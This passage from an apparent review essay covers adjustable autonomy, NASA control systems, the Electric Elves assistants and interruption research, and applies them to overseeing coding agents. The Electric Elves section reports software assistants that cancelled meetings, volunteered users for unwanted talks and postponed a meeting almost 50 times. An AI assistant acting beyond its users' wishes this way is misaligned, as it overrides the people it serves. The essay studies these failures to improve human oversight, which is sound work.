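These can vary separately. An agent that works all night in a sandbox containing one folder has a lot of autonomy in duration but very little in subsystems. A developer who worries about overnight runs could therefore keep them and limit what the agent can access.

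Dorais and colleagues want people to be able to control a system as fully as they like but seldom have to. Many coding agent setups achieve only one of these goals. An agent that asks permission for every command needs constant interaction. An agent that runs overnight and leaves a 3,000-line log needs none, but a developer who wants to step in at 2 a.m. can hardly do so.

Dorais and colleagues also wanted to keep people involved because it makes a rover simpler to build. Much of the work on a fully autonomous rover goes into handling situations it will probably never encounter. A rover that can call for help doesn't have to handle those situations alone.

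### Where a person can step in

NASA's Johnson Space Center and its contractors built a control system called 3T, after its three tiers. The bottom tier consists of skills, small programs that each keep one thing steady, such as the acidity of a tank. In the middle tier, a sequencer turns skills on and off, checks whether each action had its intended effect, and tries something else if it didn't. For example, if a chamber stays cold after the sequencer turns on a heater, the sequencer can turn on a second one. In the top tier, a planner decides which sequences to run, given the goals and the resources and time available.

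In 1997, four people spent 91 days in a sealed chamber, while plants in a separate chamber turned the crew's carbon dioxide into oxygen. 3T controlled the flow of gas between the crew, the plants and a waste incinerator. As Dorais and colleagues describe it, a person could replace the automation at any tier. An engineer could choose the overall strategy in place of the planner, or order the individual actions in place of the sequencer. She could also switch off automatic oxygen transfer, reroute the gas by hand and then switch the automation back on. Her commands went through the same software, which did not overwrite them while she was in control.

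The 3T system ran around the clock for 73 days. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation. With 3T, routine gas transfer took 6 to 8 hours of shift work a week, plus more time for incinerations and harvests. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the 16 hours covered all of life support and 3T ran only one part of it.

NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory took a different approach with the Remote Agent, which they designed for spacecraft far from any operator. It has four parts:

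- A mission manager holds the goals for the whole mission, which may last years, and passes them on in short periods of perhaps two weeks. It also holds back fuel that later periods will need.
- A planner turns each period's goals into a detailed plan with flexible timing.
- An executive carries out the plan and coordinates the spacecraft's systems.
- A diagnosis component compares sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. If a sensor shows a closed valve but every other reading implies an open one, it reports the valve as open. When a command fails, it looks for another way to get the same effect.

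Ground staff could control Deep Space One, the probe that carried the Remote Agent, in four ways. They could send a traditional list of timed commands, or a conditional list that the software could repair when something failed. They could also issue occasional commands while the software followed its own plan, or leave everything to the software.

A developer can intervene in a coding agent's work at similar points. She can change the goal, edit the plan, reorder the steps or run a single command herself. The thirty-day limit on deleted documents belongs in the goal or the plan, which a person who only answers permission prompts cannot change.

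### Why mission managers distrusted autonomy

The Remote Agent was supposed to control Deep Space One for the whole mission. Managers cut that to partial control during two weeks when nothing critical was happening. Even then, an error in how parallel tasks interacted made the Remote Agent's executive freeze in flight. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, describes the Remote Agent as one of the rare cases of advanced automation that flew. Another system was put on a satellite only after the satellite had finished its main mission.

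Freed and colleagues, who worked on such software at NASA, thought the managers' distrust was understandable. The software's decisions were hard to inspect and therefore to evaluate. Much of the software came from research projects, where people write code to publish something new, and the rest was usually custom-built, so the mission would be its first real use. Airlines can test automation over many flights with pilots ready to take over, but space missions are too infrequent for that and leave much less room for error.

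Their remedy was to increase autonomy in small steps. A manager who is used to timed commands might first let the software adjust the timing, then the order of the actions, then the method for reaching a goal. The software would choose which goals to pursue only later. They warn that the early steps, which are meant to build trust, may do little to reduce costs or raise productivity.

The best evidence for this approach comes from a system that recycled waste water at Johnson Space Center. It had more than 200 sensors and actuators, and 3T ran it unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75% of the test. Engineers did not trust it at first. During construction and the first three months of operation, they wanted to be able to command everything down to individual pumps and valves, and someone stayed overnight to watch. They then decided it could run overnight alone.

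Most of the later problems arose because nobody was watching. About every six weeks, faulty data from the wider network cut the sequencer off from the skills, usually in the six hours between the last check at night and the arrival of staff in the morning. The pumps and valves stayed at their last settings. Once, a pump emptied a tank and then forced air into the filter beds. Another time, the system sucked air into its membranes and ruined them. The team added timers to the skills that put each subsystem into a safe state after about five minutes without contact.

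Engineers also lost track of a system they seldom looked at, and when something went wrong they needed considerable time to work out what it had been doing. In response, the team added diagrams of the current state, performance histories and alarms. The team also had the software record its state every thirty seconds, which made restarting easier after the roughly 25 hardware failures that halted the test.

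Another fix dealt with permissions. When engineers flushed some tubes by hand, the pressure dropped and triggered an automatic shutdown. The team gave them a button that disabled the shutdown for twenty minutes and then re-enabled it automatically. Auto-approve settings in coding tools could expire the same way, so that a developer who lets an agent alter the test database for one repair doesn't leave that permission on for the next month.

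This is one case, reported by the people who built the software, with no comparison system. It does show that trained engineers moved from constant monitoring to occasional checks after working with the same equipment for a long time, and that the safeguards for unattended running came partly from failures nobody had predicted.

### Automating a written procedure one step at a time

Spacecraft crews follow written procedures, and *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, describes how to set autonomy within them. A person marks each step as manual, automated or "consent", which means the software does the step after someone approves it. The procedure contains both instructions for a person and commands for the software, so switching a step between manual and automated doesn't alter the text. At NASA, a changed procedure must be recertified. The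 procedure's writer can also make a step permanently manual, for example because flight rules require human approval.

They tried this on a procedure for diagnosing a power switch on the International Space Station after it trips unexpectedly, using a detailed simulator in place of the station. They ran the 16 steps once all manually and once with eight automated, and the software completed both versions correctly. The automated version seemed faster, mainly because nobody had to find the right display before reading a value, but they report no times and call this evidence anecdotal. The test shows that the method works but gives little evidence of how much effort it saves.

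The details that Schreckenghost and colleagues had to add to the procedures are more useful for coding agents. A person can follow the instruction "close the switch" because her training covers when it is safe to do so. The software needs those conditions in writing, and the team found that the existing procedures often left them out. Similarly, the restore ticket leaves out the thirty-day promise because the people who wrote it could assume that a colleague would know about the promise.

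NASA could recover the missing conditions because flight controllers repeat procedures whose steps are known in advance. A software team can do the same for recurring work, such as releasing a new version or upgrading a library, and mark each step as manual, consent or automated. A new feature has no procedure yet, and the closest thing to one is the agent's plan, which applies only to that ticket.

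In this system a person chooses the setting of each step. Some robotics projects let the software choose, an approach that goes by names such as sliding autonomy. Schreckenghost and colleagues mention a system by Heger and Singh for robots that assemble structures. It has four levels of autonomy, lets a robot ask a person for help, and uses a probability model to work out when a task should pass between robot and person.

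### Handing control back

When a person finishes her part of a job, the software has to continue from wherever she left things, which Freed and colleagues regard as one of the main difficulties. An astronaut may forget to open a valve, or put a tool down at a slightly different angle from the one assumed in the robot's program. The software then acts on incorrect information. They recommend sending manual commands through the control software where possible, so that it has a record of them, and otherwise checking the state with sensors or asking the person to confirm it.

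Coding agents have an advantage here, since version control shows exactly which lines a developer changed while the agent was paused, though not why she changed them. An agent that finds its delete function rewritten can see the new code and still restore the old behaviour two steps later because it is still following its original plan. Version control also doesn't record changes made outside the repository. If the developer changes a database setting through a web page, the agent has the same problem as with the astronaut's valve, and needs either a way to read the setting or a message from her.

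### When nobody answers

Horvitz's thresholds, described earlier, determine whether an agent asks the user, on the assumption that the user will reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, dealt with users who might reply in five minutes, in two days or never. They replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence such as asking the user, waiting up to five minutes, postponing the deadline, asking again, and then deciding without her.

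To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each one. For "ask, wait until time T, then act", it is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q(user) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

- P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t.
- Q(user) and Q(agent) are the expected quality of a decision by the user and by the agent, including the harm from possible mistakes.
- W(t) is the total cost of having made everyone wait until t.

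The first part covers cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers cases where she doesn't and the agent decides at T.

The best T comes from asking what one more minute of waiting would bring. If no reply has come yet, there is some chance that one will arrive in the next minute, and it would improve the decision by Q(user) − Q(agent). Against that stands one more minute of delay. The agent should therefore keep waiting while

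response rate × value of the answer > cost of delay per minute

In the previous section's second-screen example, the agent was 50% sure the developer wanted the edit. An answer was worth 6 minutes on average, after subtracting the time the developer took to give it. The table uses the average reply times that Scerri and colleagues estimated for their own users.

| Average time to reply | Response rate per minute | Wait if a minute's delay costs less than |
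|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (at her computer) | 0.2 | 1.2 minutes |
| 1 hour (on a handheld device) | 0.017 | 0.1 minutes |
| 2 days (a decision she puts off) | 0.00035 | 0.002 minutes |

If a developer sits idle until the agent finishes, she loses a minute for each minute of delay, and the agent should wait only for the reviewer at her computer. If the developer has other work and loses only 0.05 minutes per minute of delay, the agent should also wait for the reviewer with the handheld device. It should hardly ever wait two days for an answer worth six minutes.

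If the response rate and the harm from delay stay constant, an agent that was right to wait at the start is still right to wait an hour later, because nothing in the calculation has changed. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this. A fixed time-out therefore needs another justification. The harm from delay may rise, for instance because a release is due at five o'clock. Or the silence may be informative, since a reviewer who normally answers in five minutes and has said nothing for an hour has probably gone home.

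The rule also accounts for only the next minute. At 2 a.m. the response rate is close to zero, so the rule would have the agent act at once, even if the reviewer arrives at nine and the work isn't needed until noon. An agent that can foresee the rise in the response rate should compare whole strategies instead.

Buying time is worthwhile if it reduces the harm from waiting by more than the disruption of arranging it. Scerri and colleagues found that it helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply. A user who almost never answers won't answer in the extra time, and one who answers quickly doesn't need it. On the restore ticket, the agent could buy time by leaving the second screen out of this release and listing it as an open question.

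### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed this model after an earlier design failed in their office. The Electric Elves were software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had one, called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch. Friday's hardest routine task was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time.

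The first version of Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, asked the user what she wanted done, and asked whether it should decide such cases alone in future. It learned from the answers one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When it asked under these rules, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming.

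The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. That led to new failures. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give. A third, which had no time limit, cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. A fourth postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each, because it was following learned rules that didn't account for the annoyance to everyone else.

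The replacement was a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each situation that could follow. A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every situation, taking later steps into account. The model for one meeting had 2,800 situations, defined by factors such as the user's location, the time left and the number of earlier postponements. It assigned a large penalty to wrongly cancelling a meeting and ruled out a fourth postponement.

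The table gives the expected utility of four strategies in three of the situations that Scerri and colleagues calculated. Higher is better.

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
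| Large meeting, user away and not an active participant | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking first is much better than deciding at once for small meetings, but no better for a large one when the user is away. The enormous negative numbers come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. No meeting can waste that much time, so the figures support limiting the wait but don't show how bad an unlimited wait would be.

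Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays itself. None of the four kinds of failure happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Some users began arriving a minute or two before meetings in case Friday decided they were late.

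The evaluation was limited because the users belonged to the research group that built the system, nobody measured the time the system saved, and there was no comparison group without it. But the old and new versions handled largely the same decisions for largely the same people, so the disappearance of the serious failures is fairly good evidence that a plain time-out helped cause them.

When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for postponing a meeting, Friday asked most often at intermediate values. It could act when the penalty was low, because a mistake did little harm, and could safely leave the schedule alone when the penalty was very high. A coding agent can likewise leave out a risky change without asking, unless the ticket requires it.

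The other result is that the elaborate model was sometimes unnecessary. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would speak at research meetings. These were so alike that three lines of code closed them within hours of when the full model did. The code waited for the human leader and then decided. A team whose reviewers answer routine questions at a steady pace could probably manage with one simple rule.

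Users could add constraints to the model. Some users barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and some required it to ask before acting in certain situations. These constraints took priority over expected utility. No user was able or willing to give ten constraints, so the model still had to make most decisions.

### How many agents one person can run

Robot operators had a related problem, because a person helping one robot neglects the others. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far. Goodrich and colleagues (2001), whose experiment Scerri and colleagues describe, compared four ways of controlling a robot. The operator could steer it directly, give it points to drive to, indicate regions of interest and let it choose the points, or leave it fully autonomous. The more the robot could do alone, the less its performance suffered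 from neglect. When it had the operator's full attention, though, more detailed guidance gave better results.

Fan-out is the number of robots or agents that one person can keep working. If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, each cycle takes 25 minutes, and the simplest estimate is

fan-out = (neglect time + attention time) ÷ attention time = 25 ÷ 5 = 5

This estimate assumes that each agent needs help just as the developer finishes with the previous one. In practice, two agents will often need her at once. If run times and attention times follow exponential distributions with these averages (a standard assumption in queueing theory), each of the five agents waits about 6 minutes per cycle for her. Together they do as much work as four agents that never wait. She is still busy 80% of the time, and her free time comes in gaps too irregular for much work of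 her own.

Switching between agents lowers fan-out further. If the developer needs five minutes to remember what an agent was doing before she can give it five minutes of useful attention, fan-out drops from 5 to 3. The engineers at the water system had this difficulty with a single installation they knew well, so a developer with five agents in unfamiliar parts of the code will probably find it harder.

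Longer runs raise fan-out only if the attention they need grows more slowly than the work. One person can supervise nine agents if each runs for 40 minutes and still needs only 5 minutes of attention. If the longer run produces twice as much code and takes twice as long to check, fan-out stays at five. Better agents may therefore increase the lines of code each developer supervises without increasing the number of agents.

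Queues also affect whether an agent should wait for a reply. Scerri and colleagues point out that handing many decisions to one user lowers the chance of a quick reply to any of them, though their model treats each decision separately. If five agents each calculate that a question is worth asking, together they can slow the developer's replies so much that most of the questions are not worth asking. Software that manages several agents should therefore keep one shared queue and put the question for which delay would do the most harm at the top.

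### Observing, predicting and directing each other

All these systems ask who should be in control. Johnson and colleagues, whose criticism of autonomy levels came up earlier, think this leaves out much of what makes joint work succeed. In *Coactive Design* (2014), they argue that designers should begin with the ways in which the person and the machine depend on each other. Each side then needs three things from the other:

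- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task.
- Predictability: each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

Designers should provide enough of each to support the work and no more, since too much information can also be a problem.

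Their method begins with a list of subtasks and the knowledge or skill each one requires. For each subtask, the designer rates how well one party could do it alone and how much the other could help. The help may be essential, or it may only make the work more reliable or efficient. A robot that recognises coffee mugs most of the time can work alone but will do better if a person can correct it.

In the restore ticket, the method separates subtasks that look alike in the code. The agent can find every function that deletes documents, and the developer could add little. It can also write the restore button alone, although she may improve the wording. But it cannot know how long the company is allowed to keep deleted documents, so it needs her help, which she can give only if the plan states what happens to documents that nobody restores. The method therefore identifies a specific line that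 the plan needs, which the label "medium autonomy" would not do. However, it works only if someone lists retention as a subtask, and a person who thinks of that has already found most of the problem.

Each remedy can also create a new dependency. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the missing sight, but the person now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an agent that writes its own tests saves the developer that work, but she then needs a way to see what the tests leave out.

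The direct evidence for coactive design is limited. In an earlier paper, also called *Coactive Design*, Johnson and colleagues describe a pilot study in which twelve people, in teams of two to eight, collected coloured blocks from rooms in a set order. Nobody could see into the other rooms. About 60% of their messages reported where blocks were or how a task was going, and few of these were strictly necessary. As the required order became more complex, progress reports came to dominate. No software agents took part, so the study doesn't show what people would want to hear from a machine. The 2014 paper adds results from a robotics contest with 26 teams, but a contest can't separate the effect of a design method from the skill of the team that used it.

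Other projects give the argument some support. In a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, scientists remotely directed a rover in a desert. They had trouble understanding why it made certain decisions, and Johnson and colleagues report that this lack of transparency became the biggest problem as the rover's autonomy increased. In Fong's 2001 work on collaborative control, a robot could ask its operator narrow questions such as "Are these rocks?" and decide for itself if no answer came in time. The operator could help with one uncertain judgement without taking over the driving.

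The water system suggests that control levels and visibility both matter. Engineers first demanded manual control of every pump, but once they had stopped watching, they most needed a quick way to see what the system had been doing. Coding tools have followed a similar course, with detailed permission settings but often only a log and a closing summary to explain an overnight run.

### What carries over to software

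Friday had to choose between waiting and acting, because a meeting either starts on time or it doesn't. A coding agent can often do both. It can ask how long to keep deleted documents and build the restore button in the meantime, since the button doesn't depend on the answer. It can also guess on a separate branch (a parallel copy of the code) and discard the branch if the guess was wrong. Scerri and colleagues suggested letting an agent decide and the user reverse the decision as a future extension of their model. This is routine in a repository, and it makes delays much less harmful. An agent that can keep working therefore has less reason to give up on getting an answer.

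The agent could build two versions, one that keeps documents for thirty days and one that keeps them indefinitely. This would take little of the developer's time if she could choose from a short description, but if she had to read both versions, she would have twice as much to review in exchange for being asked one less question.

Testing is also easier because a team can run an agent's code thousands of times in a copy of the system before any customer uses it, which spaceflight engineers could not do. Stopping an agent is usually safe too, since it normally leaves some unfinished files that nobody is using, whereas a pump that keeps its last setting can destroy a filter. The exceptions are actions outside the copy, such as a change to a live database that stops halfway. Those actions need an equivalent of the water system's timers and a safe state defined before the change begins.

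Trust may carry over less well to coding agents. The water engineers watched one system do one job for three months, and the same software kept running afterwards. A coding agent gets a different ticket each time, and its maker may replace the underlying model within months. A good record on interface changes is weak evidence about database changes, and a record with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. Freed and colleagues' small steps still make sense, but a team would have to take them separately for each kind of work and repeat some of them after a major update.

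Some numbers in the waiting rule are also easier to get than others. A team can measure how fast its reviewers reply from its own message history, and can roughly estimate how much harm an hour's delay does. The gap in quality between the reviewer's answer and the agent's guess is harder to estimate. Scerri and colleagues could do it because Friday faced the same few decisions hundreds of times. Requests to upgrade a library or rerun a failed test also recur, so a team could learn when its agents should stop waiting for answers to those. But a question such as how long to keep deleted documents may come up only once, leaving the team no earlier cases to learn from.

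## Laboratory experiments on interruption and monitoring

The models described so far assume that each question takes a set number of minutes of the developer's time, and mostly that she can judge the agent's work once she looks at it. Psychologists were testing both assumptions long before coding agents existed. They have interrupted people during tasks and observed how they recovered, and asked people to supervise a machine and take over when it failed. Most participants were students doing simple tasks, so the results are better evidence of what helps or hurts performance than of how large the effects are.

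### Four ways to interrupt someone

In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) tested four ways for software to interrupt someone's work. The last column applies each one to a question from a coding agent.

| Method | What happens | A coding agent's question |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The interruption takes over the screen at once | A dialog opens over the developer's editor |
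| Negotiated | A signal appears, and the person chooses when to respond | A badge appears, and she opens it when she likes |
| Mediated | Another program decides when to let the interruption through | A tool holds the question until she commits her code |
| Scheduled | Interruptions arrive at fixed times | Questions arrive together once an hour |

The main task was a video game in which diplomats jumped from an embassy and the player moved stretcher-bearers to bounce each one three times to safety. Every few seconds a matching task came up, in which the player picked one of two coloured shapes to match a third. The matching task hid the game, which kept running underneath. In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced each matching task and the player pressed a key to see it. The mediated version counted the diplomats on screen and held back the matching tasks while there were many.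 The scheduled version delivered them every 25 seconds.

Thirty-six people, most of them recruited from an engineering school, played under all four methods and also did each task by itself. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and included 59 diplomats and 80 matching tasks.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest key presses per diplomat saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
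| Fewest wrong matches | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Matching tasks completed | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Shortest delay before a match was done | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Speed at a match once it was on screen | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

One player saved 80 of 118 diplomats with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. These scores illustrate the differences, but they come from only one person.

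McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, but that immediate interruption is better when small delays in handling the interruption matter a great deal. Few of a coding agent's questions are that urgent. Even a question about an irreversible command can usually wait, because the harness can hold the command back until someone answers. But a dialog over the editor is justified if the agent is already damaging a live database.

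A drawback of negotiation is that people put things off. Players left more matching tasks undone when they could choose when to be interrupted. A developer who can ignore a notification badge will sometimes ignore it all afternoon, and the agent then needs one of the strategies that Scerri and colleagues worked out for when a person doesn't respond.

Seventeen players liked the negotiated method best, but five ranked it last. Players' rankings agreed fairly well with how they had performed under each method, while their opinions of their own skill at handling interruptions predicted nothing. They ranked the methods after using them, so they may have liked the ones that had gone well. The agreement between ranking and performance is still a reason to let developers choose a method after a trial period rather than on the first day.

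McFarlane also noticed behaviour that the experiment wasn't designed to measure. Many players who opened the queue of matching tasks felt they had to finish everything in it, although they were free to go back to the game. A developer who opens one agent's question and sees four more underneath may also feel they have to answer them all.

### Waiting for a lull

The mediated version tested interruptions at natural breaks by delivering matching tasks when the game was quiet. Players made fewer wrong matches, did each match faster and hit fewer wrong keys than with immediate interruption. They did not save significantly more diplomats, and players who chose when to do the matching tasks saved more than either group.

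The rule for finding a lull was probably too crude. It counted diplomats, but the player cared about when the next one would need a bounce, which she could see for herself. The software also let tasks through once the queue grew too long, however busy the game was, and the player then had to clear the whole queue before returning to the game. Interrupting during lulls does seem to help, since players did better on the game with the methods that they said interrupted them at easy moments.

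A coding tool has better signals for when to interrupt than a count of diplomats. A developer who has just committed her code, or whose tests have just passed, has probably finished a piece of work and has less to keep in her head. It seems sensible to hold an agent's question until then, with a limit on the wait. The results support showing a badge in the meantime, so that a developer who is stuck or bored can take the question early.

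### Getting back to the code

Interrupting a developer with a question takes more of their time than answering it does. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber studied how programmers resume work, using 9,899 recorded sessions from 85 people. Twelve worked at one company and the rest were volunteers. A new session began whenever someone returned to the programming software after at least 15 minutes without activity. The researchers measured the time from the start of a session to the first edit.

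Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of the sessions that included any editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. They made their first edit in the method (a named block of code) where they had left off in only 17% of the 1,213 sessions with detailed navigation records, and more than half the time they looked at other code before doing so.

These times are an upper limit on how long it takes to recover from a break. The recordings don't show why anyone stopped, and a programmer who seemed idle may have been reading documentation. One who made her first edit half an hour after returning may have been debugging, as Parnin and Rugaber suggest, or may have started on something new, rather than trying to find her place. *Programmer Interrupted*, which summarises a slightly larger version of the same data, says that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to start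 editing again. Much of that time may be ordinary work that would have come before the edit anyway, though people often quote such figures as the time lost to an interruption.

Even so, remembering an agent's task could easily take longer than the five minutes assumed in the earlier fan-out example. If it takes ten minutes, one developer can keep about 2.3 agents busy instead of three.

### What a handoff message should contain

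Programmers mostly rely on notes to find their place again after an interruption, but there is good evidence that automatic records of their recent activity work better. Parnin and DeLine, in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2010), surveyed 371 programmers and then tested two such records in a laboratory study. The records differed in structure (a summary or a chronological list) and in content (names of program parts or snippets of code). Programmers with either record completed their tasks at twice the rate of those with notes alone, and the format mattered much less than having a record.

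Small cues can also affect how quickly people resume a task. Parnin and Rugaber describe an experiment in which people took longer if the mouse pointer had moved from the last button they clicked to the corner of the screen. Andrews (2009) reports that a warning before an interruption can shorten the time to resume, and explains that people can use the gap to rehearse what they have just finished or to fix in mind what they will do next.

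This suggests that when an agent asks for a decision, it should also say which code it has changed, what it has finished and what comes next. If the agent on the restore ticket does ask about expiry, it could write: "Customers can now restore deleted documents, but nothing ever erases them. How long should we keep them? I have changed the delete function and its tests. The database change comes next and depends on your answer. Until you reply, I am working on the restore button." The last two sentences, which are based on the waiting problem and not on the resumption experiments, let the developer see how much a delay would matter without opening the code.

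The developer also has to find her way back to her own work. Her editor can help with this, though the agent's message can't. The editor could give her a few seconds to finish a line or write a note, then open the question beside her files, leaving them and her cursor where they were.

### Watching a machine work

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave her the tasks they can't work out how to automate. She has to monitor the system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the first irony, that a more advanced system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. An operator without the skill to do the job wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if she had to take over.

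Software teams can expect something similar. If an agent makes all the routine database changes, the developer is left with the one that fails halfway through. She will have had less recent practice than she would have had without the agent, and practice on routine changes was part of how she learned to handle difficult ones.

People can lose situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing now and what it is likely to do next, faster than they lose skill. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, gave people an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules, to help with a navigation task. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris point to several causes,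 including a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information, and complacency, the tendency to check a machine less after it has been right for a long time.

### Automation and recovery from failure

The lumberjack effect is the hypothesis that more automation helps while it works but hurts more when it fails. It is named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of a system from least to most automated and calculated the rank correlation between automation and each outcome. A correlation of +1 means the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

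| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four correlations are in the expected direction, but they describe the order of the results, not the size of the differences in seconds or mistakes. The individual experiments also disagree. Workload rose with automation in two of the twelve, and awareness improved in two of the eleven.

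The trade-off looked much steeper when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that spanned both kinds of automation, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure comes from only two experiments, so it is tentative. A separate flight simulation, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), is consistent with this pattern. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided whether to fire than when the computer did everything.

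Coding agents routinely choose the edit as well as find the code. A team could instead have the developer make the few decisions that matter most, such as how long to keep deleted documents. Approving a choice the agent has already made may do less to maintain her awareness, especially if she approves by reflex.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effects among licensed nuclear operators working through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. The operators' awareness increased with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear. They advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

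Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the software that guided the operators through their procedures kept working correctly. The study also had no measure of routine performance. It tested awareness by asking which readings were important, and an experienced operator could answer that without knowing their values. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

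The point about the valve is right, and it makes the study more useful for software teams, because developers deal with both kinds of failure. Using an agent to help find out why a live service broke resembles the control room, and the study gives no reason to think that more automation hurts there. The older experiments are closer to cases where the agent itself has misunderstood the ticket. Wickens and colleagues concede that they had little data on real operators in 2014, and regard the effect in complex work as an open question.

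A newer test supports part of the effect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. Software highlighted aircraft that might be on a collision course for half of the students, and resolved the conflicts itself for the other half. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the missed conflicts, a little under half a standard deviation, but they fixed about as many and raised fewer false alarms.

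In the same study, students caught more of the conflicts the software missed when their trust in it was above their own average, which doesn't fit a simple account of complacency. An earlier experiment by the same group had found that rising trust made people slower. Students were about 1.4 times less likely to fix a missed conflict for each point their fatigue rose above its usual level on a ten-point scale, and 1.75 times less likely for each point of workload. The end of a busy day is therefore probably the worst time for a developer to review an agent's riskiest work.

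Clearer displays could plausibly help people keep track of automation, and what happened at the water recycling system fits this idea. Slides from NASA recommend making automation more transparent for the same reason. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

### Responding and being ready

Drivers can take the wheel quickly after a warning and still not know what the traffic around them is doing. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond. They also recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. The study doesn't show how long drivers need after taking the wheel before they drive well again. Earlier findings on how partly automated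 driving affects workload and how often drivers look away from the road are mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

The programming data show a similar gap between responding and resuming work. Laboratory studies usually time a person's first physical response on returning to a task, such as a mouse click, which takes seconds. Parnin and Rugaber timed the first edit, which usually took minutes. A fast reply to an agent's question is therefore weak evidence that the developer understood it. Similarly, if an edit goes ahead unless she vetoes it within ten seconds, she has time to press a key but not to work out whether the edit should be stopped.

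### From minutes to hours

Some differences between these experiments and real work with agents make the laboratory results too pessimistic. McFarlane's game kept running while the player was away, and every diplomat who fell was lost, whereas a developer's half-written function is still there when she gets back. Two aircraft on a collision course also keep moving, while an agent's mistake usually stays in a branch.

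Other differences work in the opposite direction. Matching a shape takes a moment and was unrelated to the other task in the game, whereas an agent's question is usually about code, as is the work it interrupts. McFarlane cites earlier research, some of it weak, in which interruptions harmed memory more when they were complex or resembled the original task. In another study he cites, interruptions improved performance on simple work but worsened it on complex work, which clearly includes programming.

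The monitoring experiments are less like an overnight run, because their participants were watching. Griffiths and colleagues' students sat through three half-hour sessions in which the software failed every 15 minutes on average. An air traffic simulation from 2026, *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, lasted 24 minutes. A developer who opens eight hours of finished work in the morning hasn't been watching it. She has to build her awareness from the record, as the engineers at the water system did, and nobody can estimate how long that takes by scaling up 12 seconds. She may also get no warning of a problem. The air traffic simulator sounded an alarm if a student let two aircraft get too close, but no alarm goes off when a feature breaks a promise to customers.

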